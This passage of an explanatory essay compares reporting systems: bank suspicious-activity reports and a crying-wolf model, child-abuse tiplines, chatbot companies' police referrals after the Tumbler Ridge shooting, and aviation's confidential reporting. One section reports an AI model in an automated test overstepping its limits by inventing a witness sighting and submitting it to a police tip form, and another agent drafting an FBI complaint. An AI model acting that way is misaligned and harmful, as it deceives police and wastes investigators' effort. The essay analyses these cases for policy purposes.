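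Duplicate reports are a serious problem for such a clearinghouse, because several companies can use similar models to search the same program and find the same vulnerability. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes how CISA's reporting tool for Gold Eagle tries to identify duplicates and help confirm that a vulnerability is real. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much, but thought the program could help organizations decide what to fix first. That would be useful, since finding vulnerabilities is getting easier much faster than fixing them is. However, Gold Eagle does not collect reports of AI systems that harm people through ordinary mistakes.

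Some proposals would send more information from the government to developers. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an "AI threat fusion center". Hersman argues that developers know what their models can do, while intelligence agencies know which hostile groups are trying to obtain dangerous capabilities, and that secrecy stops them from sharing what they know. She is particularly worried about biological weapons, for which companies and agencies have no established information-sharing channel like those for cyberattacks.

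CISA maintained 1,991 active security clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General, so there is a precedent for sharing secrets with companies. But biological misuse is rare, as Hersman points out, so a center would have few past cases to compare with a new report and no equivalent of a list of addresses to block. Its staff would mostly exchange judgments about what particular people might intend. That work is much closer to what the original fusion centers did than to what an ISAC does, and it would need reviewers who can distinguish a biology student from someone who intends to poison people.

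## Reports that banks and online platforms file about their users

Sharing threat indicators is voluntary, but American banks and online platforms must report on their own customers and can face heavy penalties if they don't. They have no quotas, but the fear of missing a case can produce as many weak reports as the quotas DHS gave its officials at fusion centers.

### The duty to report suspicious customers

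Banks in the United States must file a *bank suspicious activity report* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction may involve money laundering or certain other crimes. According to FinCEN guidance (2025), the requirement applies to transactions of at least $5,000. A bank has 30 days to file after it first notices the suspicious facts, or up to 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect.

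Banks file a different form, the *currency transaction report*, when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it looks suspicious. A man who deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row may be splitting up drug money to avoid this form, which is itself a crime, or he may own a busy restaurant. The bank's staff can see his deposits but not where he got the cash.

If the bank's staff report the man needlessly, they lose an hour or two and nobody fines the bank. He won't complain, because the law forbids the bank to tell him about the report. If they don't report him and he turns out to be a launderer, the bank may be fined. In October 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, its largest penalty ever against a bank, and put it under an independent monitor for four years. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million, according to Morrison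 Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

TD Bank's failures were far worse than an honest misjudgment. Some of its employees helped move illicit money, as America's Credit Unions' *TD Bank to Pay Record $3 Billion for BSA/AML Violations* recounts, and many of the reports it did file were so inaccurate that they misled the police. A careful bank has little reason to fear a penalty of that size. But its staff can't be sure which failures regulators will punish, and filing a report takes little effort.

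### The crying wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts, then at Princeton, modeled the consequences of this imbalance in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). The model has one bank, one government and one money transfer, which may or may not be laundering.

1. The bank decides whether to pay for a check on the transfer. A check tells it whether the transfer looks suspicious, and is usually but not always right.
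2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it some staff time.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed.
4. If investigators prove laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a report cannot convey how strongly the bank suspects the customer, so the government cannot tell a faint suspicion from a near certainty. The second is that the government fines the bank only for failing to report, never for reporting someone innocent, because nobody can reconstruct later what the bank's staff knew at the time.

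Suppose there are 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The bank will then find 180 transfers suspicious, 90 of them laundering and 90 innocent. Of the other 820, 10 (1.2%) will be laundering. Suppose also that a check costs the bank $10 and a report costs it $100. The government investigates each transfer hard enough that its chance of learning the truth equals the chance that the transfer is laundering, which is 50% for a reported transfer and 1.2% for an unreported one.

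If the bank doesn't report an innocent-looking transfer, it pays a fine only when the transfer is laundering and investigators find out. The chance of both is 1.2% of 1.2%, or about one in 6,700. With a fine of $500,000, not reporting the transfer therefore costs the bank $74 on average. That is less than a report costs, so the bank reports only the 180 transfers it actually suspects. With a fine of $1 million, the average rises to $149, which is more than a report costs, so the bank reports all 1,000 transfers.

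| Fine for a missed case | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Launderers caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 |
| $500,000 | 180 | 50% | 45 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 10% | 10 |

Investigators learn the truth about 100 transfers in every row. With the middle fine, they can choose those 100 well. With the highest fine, they do no better than choosing at random, as they would if banks reported nothing. A very low fine also fails, because in this example the bank won't pay for checks unless the fine is at least about $25,500.

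Takáts concluded that fines should go down when the crime becomes more harmful. Investigators then work harder on every transfer, including those that banks have not reported, so missed cases are more likely to be discovered and the same fine puts more pressure on banks. After September 11, the US government increased its investigative efforts but raised fines as well.

Besides lower fines, he suggested a safe harbor, in which regulators would promise not to fine a bank for some period if it had a good reporting record. He also suggested charging banks a fee for each report, because every weak report makes the others harder to notice and the bank that files it doesn't bear the consequences. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of filing, and even a $1 million fine would no longer make the bank report everything. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a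 whole.

His evidence came from the United States between 1996 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Federal prosecutions for money laundering declined after peaking in 1999, although estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks increasingly filed reports whether or not they found the conduct suspicious.

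These figures fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Prosecutions started to fall before FinCEN issued its first such fine, though other penalties for laundering had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have turned to terrorism cases after September 2001, which would have reduced the number of laundering cases regardless of the quality of the reports.

Better data from Italy suggest the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspectors visited. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas the fine in Takáts's model punishes only failure to report. So pressure on banks need not make their reports worse, as long as someone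 also checks the reports' quality.

### How police use bank reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022. That is about 13,000 a day, from casinos, brokers and money transmitters as well as banks. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts only 4.1 million for the calendar year, just over half of them from banks and credit unions. The difference between the fiscal and calendar years probably doesn't explain the gap between the two totals.

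Nobody knows how many of the reports are useful. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by their lobby group, found that in 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept count, police followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. The lobby group wants lighter rules, and the figure also understates how often police use the reports, because a detective can read one without contacting the bank. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that police agencies mostly did not record what they did with the reports, so FinCEN couldn't tell banks which ones had helped.

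According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), banks and other businesses filed 167 million routine cash reports in ten years, and police opened only 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Yet an estimated 91% of police agencies called the reports important to their work. Detectives mainly search them for the name of someone they already suspect, and learn of a bank account they did not know about.

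Figures from IRS criminal investigators suggest that suspicious activity reports work in much the same way. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with some kind of report to FinCEN, but 88.6% involved a person about whom FinCEN already had at least one report. FinCEN also counts 2,795 people convicted in FBI cases who were linked to its reports, though a link does not show that the report made any difference.

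This weakens Takáts's first assumption. A real report contains names, account numbers and an explanation, and police searched FinCEN's data almost 64 million times in fiscal 2025. A thousand weak reports about other people do little to hinder a detective searching for one name, but they are a much bigger problem for an analyst looking for an unknown launderer, which is the situation Takáts modeled.

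Regulators have recently moved toward some of his remedies. The 2025 guidance told banks that deposits just below $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a report, and that they need not write down why they decided against filing. If staff have to write a memo to justify not filing, they may find it easier to file, even without the threat of a fine.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a further change. If a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering program, regulators could take certain actions over how it ran the program only for the most serious deficiencies. This would come close to Takáts's safe harbor. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and Morrison Foerster still described the changes as proposals in late October.

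Raising the dollar thresholds would do less. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling the thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

### The CyberTipline

US law puts a similar duty on online platforms. A company that becomes aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the *CyberTipline*, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run since 1998. NCMEC tries to find out where the user is, and sometimes who the child is, then passes the report to police in the user's area. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. Just over 300 companies filed almost all of them, and five companies filed more than three-quarters.

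In April 2024 Riana Pfefferkorn and other researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the tipline, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They interviewed 66 people, including police, NCMEC staff and employees of online platforms. Their summary, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, calls the tipline enormously valuable and credits it with the rescue of children. But the researchers found that police could not accurately judge which reports to investigate first.

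One reason is that platforms often leave out details. An officer might receive one report about a tasteless meme that thousands of people have forwarded and another about a man who photographed a child in his own home. If each platform says only that a user uploaded an illegal image, the two reports look the same, as they do in Takáts's model. According to Newser's *AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse May Swamp Tip Line*, the Stanford researchers' easiest remedy was for platforms to label widely shared memes as such.

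Police may need a warrant to open a file that a platform has reported. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed one to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them first. A platform can avoid this problem by having an employee view each file and say so in the report. Few companies could do that for millions of files, so police may spend the most time checking reports that platforms produced without human review.

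Duplicates are a problem too, but software handles them well. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Once NCMEC's staff have labeled a file, software recognizes later copies by their digital fingerprint, so nobody has to look at the file again. But a report that contains a duplicate image is not always a duplicate itself, because the image may be in the account of someone the police have never investigated.

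Since the study, the REPORT Act of 2024 has extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and attempts to lure children online. Platforms' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The increase mostly reflects the new duty rather than more trafficking, but the additional reports probably helped, because many described crimes that nobody had been required to report before.

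Incomplete reports are still common. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to determine where the offense had happened. NCMEC publicly named 12 companies with this problem in more than half their reports. They included Zoom, the chatbot company Character Technologies, and Elon Musk's X.AI. By early 2026, NCMEC had seen significant improvements from three of the 12: X.AI, the dating app Grindr, and Amazon AI Services, whose reports had caused the most confusion.

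### Amazon's reports on AI training data

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. According to the headline, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". The press release for a Senate bill cited the story. Six months later, Bloomberg discovered what most of the reports were, as Pfefferkorn describes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

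Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, or 78%. It had been screening its AI training data, some of which came from the public web. Software compared the files with fingerprints of known abuse images, and Amazon reported the matches. Amazon said none of the matches was AI-generated. Many were probably not abuse images, because Amazon had set the software to accept loose matches so that it would not miss anything.

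NCMEC's form contributed to the mistake because it had a single box labeled "Generative AI". A company might tick it for an AI-made image, a user's typed request for one, or an old photograph in a training set. Amazon ticked the box hundreds of thousands of times, and people who read the totals assumed the reports were about AI-made images.

NCMEC could do almost nothing with Amazon's reports because they did not include the file, its fingerprint or the place where Amazon had found it. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that she had little idea what was behind the surge. There was also no user to investigate, since Amazon had collected the data itself. But if Amazon had given a web address, NCMEC could have asked the site's host to remove the image. It sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and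 images came down after 2.6 days on average.

In a statement carried by Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon replied that it was being deliberately cautious and that its screening could not provide the same detail as its consumer services. This reasonably explains why the reports identified no user, but not why they omitted the fingerprints that the software had just used to find the matches. The form had no dedicated field for some kinds of match, but it had a free-text box.

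Pfefferkorn blamed both sides. Amazon could have explained the reports in a few sentences when it began sending them. NCMEC could have asked why Amazon's AI division was suddenly sending over 2,000 reports a day, up from 84 a day in 2024. If NCMEC did ask, the public did not hear the answer. Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board and pays for some of its computing, so the two organizations knew each other.

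NCMEC published a breakdown for the whole of 2025 in March 2026.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number (at least) |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other companies, training data | 12,000 |
| Users altering abuse images with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from uploads and prompts | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
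| Other exploitation involving AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

The three rows on users making, altering or possessing images add up to about 182,000 reports, an eighth of the headline total of 1.5 million. That is still a serious problem, and larger than Pfefferkorn could have known in January, when she called such reports "very low-volume". It is hard to tell how fast the problem is growing, because the 2024 total combined the same categories. NCMEC says it is rebuilding its reporting system to record more detail, but this will help only if companies provide that detail.

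### When extra reports help

Amazon's reason for reporting broadly is that a needless report wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a missing one may leave a child with an abuser. On that view, over-reporting is acceptable if it means that no serious case is missed.

The argument works only if someone can find the serious cases among the rest. Suppose a police unit can read 1,000 reports a month and receives exactly that many, 10 of them serious, so it finds all 10. Platforms then lower their reporting threshold and send 9,000 more reports a month, five of them serious. The unit can now read only one report in ten, and if the serious ones look like the rest, it finds one or two of the 15. It would have to read about 6,700 reports a month to find 10 again.

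If the platforms mark which reports meet the old threshold, the unit can read those first, still find its 10, and use any spare time on the others. The extra reports also do little harm if software can sort them, as it does with known images, or if they stay in a database until a detective searches for a name. So a company that lowers its threshold should say so in the report and explain why it suspects the person, neither of which Amazon did.

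Urgent cases need their own route. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, about one in 400, and passed them to police as priorities. FinCEN has a separate program for recently stolen money, because a report that arrives after 30 days is too late to help someone whose savings are already abroad. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $363 million in losses to the program, and FinCEN's partners froze half of that.

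Extra reports also name more innocent people. Takáts mentions that a bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering. Newspapers found out because Dole was famous. An ordinary customer would probably never learn of such a report, and a detective who searched for the customer's name years later might take it as a sign of guilt.

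Police can avoid some of this by asking banks about particular people instead of waiting for reports. In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 requests through FinCEN, naming 6,883 people or businesses that they reasonably suspected of money laundering or terrorism. Financial institutions found matching accounts or transactions 64,259 times, and did not have to report anyone else. But because police have to name a suspect, this method cannot find a launderer or an abuser whom nobody suspects yet.

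## AI developers' reports to the police

People sometimes tell a chatbot about violent plans they have shared with nobody else, so an AI developer may learn of a dangerous person before the police do. US law requires banks and online platforms to report their users in certain cases. Chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), so each company decides when to call the police.

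### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous ChatGPT users. Software scans what people write and how they use their accounts. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context, including earlier exchanges. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or refer the case for closer investigation. In that investigation, staff rate the overall risk against set criteria and may consult mental health experts. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

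Most cases that lead to action end with a ban. Users can appeal a ban, but the policy describes no way to contest a report to the police. In 2025, OpenAI said only that it "may refer" a case of imminent danger, as quoted in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. Its commitment to report has since become firmer.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published less about its threshold. Its privacy policy allows it to tell the police about a user when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to someone, but doesn't specify when it will do so. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) examines two cases in which Anthropic told the police about a user.

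On a Friday in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and she now faces a felony charge.

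Four days is a long time to wait if a threat is imminent. Anthropic's policies don't specify who decides whether to report or how quickly, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the reviewers or their managers caused the delay.

A model's answers are weak evidence about its developer's procedures, which it cannot observe. Brinsa describes a study in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno asked models from three companies who reviews conversations and who decides to involve the police. ERNIE 5.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, replied that human moderators review threats of violence in real time. The terms for a preview of the ERNIE chatbot allow the operator to screen conversations but don't require it.

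Some services may have no reviewers. Other companies can build chatbots on Meta's Llama models, and Meta's documentation makes those companies responsible for reducing the risks. Someone OpenAI bans could move to one of these chatbots, where a threat might go unread.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

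In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that software had detected Van Rootselaar's account and that human reviewers had considered both banning it and reporting it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

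The software had therefore worked, and the dispute is over what people did after reading the conversations. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. People suing OpenAI claim that two of the reviewers considered her a credible threat (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*), but no court has yet tested that claim.

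The conversations would help show whether OpenAI's rule was too strict or its managers misapplied a reasonable one. A lower threshold would fix an overly strict rule, but misapplication would call for a way to get an independent opinion when reviewers and managers disagree. OpenAI's lawyers are trying to block the release of thousands of the messages. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT as advising, "You can still be twisted," but that line is relevant to the reviewers' decision only if ChatGPT wrote it before the ban.

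The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. If a company bans a user without telling anyone and the user comes back under another name, the company loses track of the person it was worried about, and the police never learn that there was anyone to watch.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). Canadian ministers then called the company to a meeting. In the letter that followed, O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria for reporting users more flexible, to allow for those who never mention a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it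 found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds.

Saying that the new rules would have caught this account is easy in hindsight. A better test would be to apply the rules to all the accounts that OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 and count how many other users it would have reported.

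By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. Victims' families had filed the first seven, and school staff and students filed 30 more in September. British Columbia sued later that month over OpenAI's failure to alert the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

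OpenAI first argued that a court in British Columbia should hear the cases. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account was based in California. On November 18 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It is also fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating the case and wants documents from the company, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

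### Why most flagged users are harmless

By February 2026 more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose that in a year one in a million of them, or 900 people, seriously plan to attack someone and reveal part of the plan to the chatbot. Suppose also that OpenAI's software flags 90% of these people and one in 10,000 of the other users. These rates are invented, and the software in the example may well be better than any real detector.

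The software will flag 810 dangerous people and about 90,000 harmless ones, such as crime novelists, history students and people who are angry with their boss. Less than 1% of the flagged users will be dangerous, even though the software correctly clears 99.99% of harmless users.

Human review removes most of the false alarms. Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of the dangerous people whose conversations they read, and wrongly worry about 2% of the harmless ones. If OpenAI reports everyone who worries a reviewer, the police will hear about 648 dangerous people and 1,800 harmless ones. If OpenAI instead reports only users who seem to have a definite and imminent plan, it might report 30% of the dangerous people whom the software flagged and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

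| Whom OpenAI reports | Dangerous people reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 810 | 90,000 | 0.9% | 90 |
| Users who worry a reviewer | 648 | 1,800 | 26% | 252 |
| Users with a definite, imminent plan | 243 | 90 | 73% | 657 |

The software misses 90 people whatever the threshold, perhaps because they wrote in slang or revealed only a little in each conversation. No reviewer reads what they wrote. Reviewers miss another 162 because they mistake the plans for fiction or empty anger. Under the stricter threshold, 405 more go unreported even though a reviewer read each person's conversation and was worried. If the plaintiffs are right about OpenAI's reviewers, Van Rootselaar was such a case.

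Moving from the strict threshold to the looser one adds 405 dangerous people and 1,710 harmless ones, so the police make about four needless inquiries for each additional dangerous person. Many people would accept that if an inquiry meant checking police records, but fewer would if it meant sending armed officers to someone's door.

The answer also depends heavily on how rare dangerous users are, which nobody knows. If there are only 90, the looser threshold finds about 40 more of them than the strict one but still adds 1,710 harmless people, so the police make 42 needless inquiries for each extra dangerous user found.

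OpenAI has published one real figure, more than 200 referrals to the police from July to September 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. The announcement gave no breakdown, according to *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI plans to start publishing reports in early 2027. To show whether its threshold for referrals is sensible, it would need to say how many flagged conversations its reviewers read and what the police found when they followed up.

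### The dispute over the threshold

Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a legal duty to act on its reviewers' warnings. A California case established that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. Stacey says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

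A therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can call the police. At OpenAI, ChatGPT can ask the user questions, but reviewers decide whether to call the police. The comparison with therapy is therefore imperfect, but a reviewer who has read a credible threat still knows something that a potential victim would badly want to know. The free-speech argument seems more relevant to what ChatGPT said than to what OpenAI's staff did after reading the conversation.

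Another argument for a low threshold is that a remark a reviewer finds vague could be decisive to an officer who knows that the user owns guns or has attacked someone before.

After the shooting, OpenAI defended its high threshold for referring users to the police. Its spokesperson Kayla Wood spoke of balancing privacy against public safety and avoiding the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals, according to CGTN (2026). ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* reports that the company also worried about the distress referrals could cause. Officers who expect a gunman may frighten or hurt a teenager who was writing a story. Even if the visit goes well, the teenager's name may stay in a police file for years.

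A low threshold for reporting could also stop people from seeking help. In 2025 OpenAI said that it did not report users who talked about suicide because it wanted to protect their privacy, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). The same concern applies to someone who has violent thoughts and wants to resist them. If he expects the police to find out, he may tell no one, and ChatGPT then cannot calm him down or suggest a crisis line. This harm is hard to measure because conversations that people avoid leave no record.

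Courts could give OpenAI the same reason to over-report that the bank has in the crying wolf model, if they make it pay when it fails to report an attacker but never when it reports someone harmless.

Much of the disagreement is about what the police do with a report. A lower threshold for reporting is easier to justify if trained officers first check a doubtful report against their own records and visit the user only if they find further cause for concern. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada could make this easier. A company that sends vague warnings to the nearest police station should keep its threshold high.

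### A false tip from an AI model

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website that anyone can use. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The sighting was made up, and the web page contained no description of the killer.

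In an automated test, the model was making up sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had not asked it to contact the police. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms. An engineer who wrote "destructive" may have had deleted files in mind rather than a false witness statement.

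The police said the tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives, but did not explain why. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports instead that only the notification email went to spam and that the tip itself entered police records. If so, a detective who reopened the case could have found the tip there and spent days looking for the witness.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Finding one form among a large number of test runs can reasonably take time, but once Anthropic had found it, the company needed only one phone call to tell the police that the tip was false.

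Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this case and similar ones had "minimal real-world impact". The impact in Philadelphia was minimal partly by luck, since Anthropic had no control over the police department's spam filter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

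When Aaronson and Moreno asked two other Claude models about reporting, both replied that they could not report a conversation. That may be true in an ordinary chat, but an agent with a web browser can fill in a public tip form. A model may also misinterpret a real event. In an earlier test that CBS News described, a Claude agent running a vending machine business drafted a complaint to the FBI about a "cyber financial crime", though the message never went out.

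Until now, the effort of writing a false tip has helped limit how many people send one. An AI agent can write thousands in an evening, each worded differently. Detectives who receive five tips about the same man may think they have five witnesses when one person used an agent to send them all. This is circular reporting again, but the different wording makes it harder to spot.

The obvious defenses would also turn away real witnesses. Police could reject anything that looks machine-written, but a witness who speaks little English may reasonably use an AI system to write the tip. Police could require witnesses to give their names, but some are afraid of the killer. A stricter spam filter would discard vague tips, but honest people often write vaguely.

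Tip forms could instead ask for details that the police have not published, such as what the person was wearing or which way they ran. An agent that has read only the web page could only guess at these, while a real witness may remember one or two. The form could also ask whether software is submitting the tip. Liars would ignore the question, but the police could catch honest mistakes like the one in Philadelphia if developers trained their agents to answer it truthfully. Each tip also needs a receipt number, saved in the agent's logs, so that a developer who finds a false tip can tell the police which one to withdraw.

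## Aviation's confidential reporting system

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) mostly collects reports from people about their own mistakes and the hazards they encountered at work, whereas banks, online platforms and AI developers report on other people. Pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States now send it more than 10,000 reports a month. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting, and people who propose reporting systems for AI often want to copy it.

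### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The plane hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the airline told its own pilots but had no system for passing such details to pilots elsewhere. The CIA's silence about the September 11 hijackers is less excusable, because the CIA could have told the FBI.

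The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces aviation rules, started a reporting program in spring 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more if their names never reached the regulator. That August it arranged for NASA, which does aviation research but cannot fine anyone, to receive the reports instead, and NASA began doing so in April 1976. The FAA still pays for the system, but NASA bars the people who run it from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

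### From the cockpit to the public database

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported. He was flying over California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. The controller had told him to stay out of restricted airspace, but he thought he had permission to enter and clipped its corner. Nobody was in danger, but another pilot could mishear the same words in heavier traffic.

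A report like his takes about half an hour to write. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts, typically with long careers as pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. They sort it by subject and urgency, and combine it with any other reports of the same event.
2. If it describes a hazard that someone could fix now, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever is responsible.
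3. For reports that merit full analysis, an analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything confusing.
4. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff also delete details that would identify anyone else.
5. An analyst codes the report by standard categories, a further check follows, and the report enters a database that anyone can search. NASA destroys the original.

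Hackers who broke into this system would find far fewer names than the BlueLeaks hackers did. But once NASA has returned the identification strip, it can't ask the reporter more questions or tell them what came of the report. NASA also never investigates most reports, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns readers that NASA does not verify them.

Alerts often concern small problems. One in 2023 was about a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart that showed different directions for waiting aircraft to circle, and the FAA arranged to correct them. After another, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. NASA cannot order such repairs, so whether a problem gets fixed depends on the recipient of the alert.

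In June 2026, the system received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). It received more than 500 reports per working day, nearly as many as the 610 fusion center drafts that Senate staff collected from a 13-month period. NASA's analysts can keep up partly because they first decide only how to sort a report, whereas four DHS offices had to agree before anyone outside the department could read a draft.

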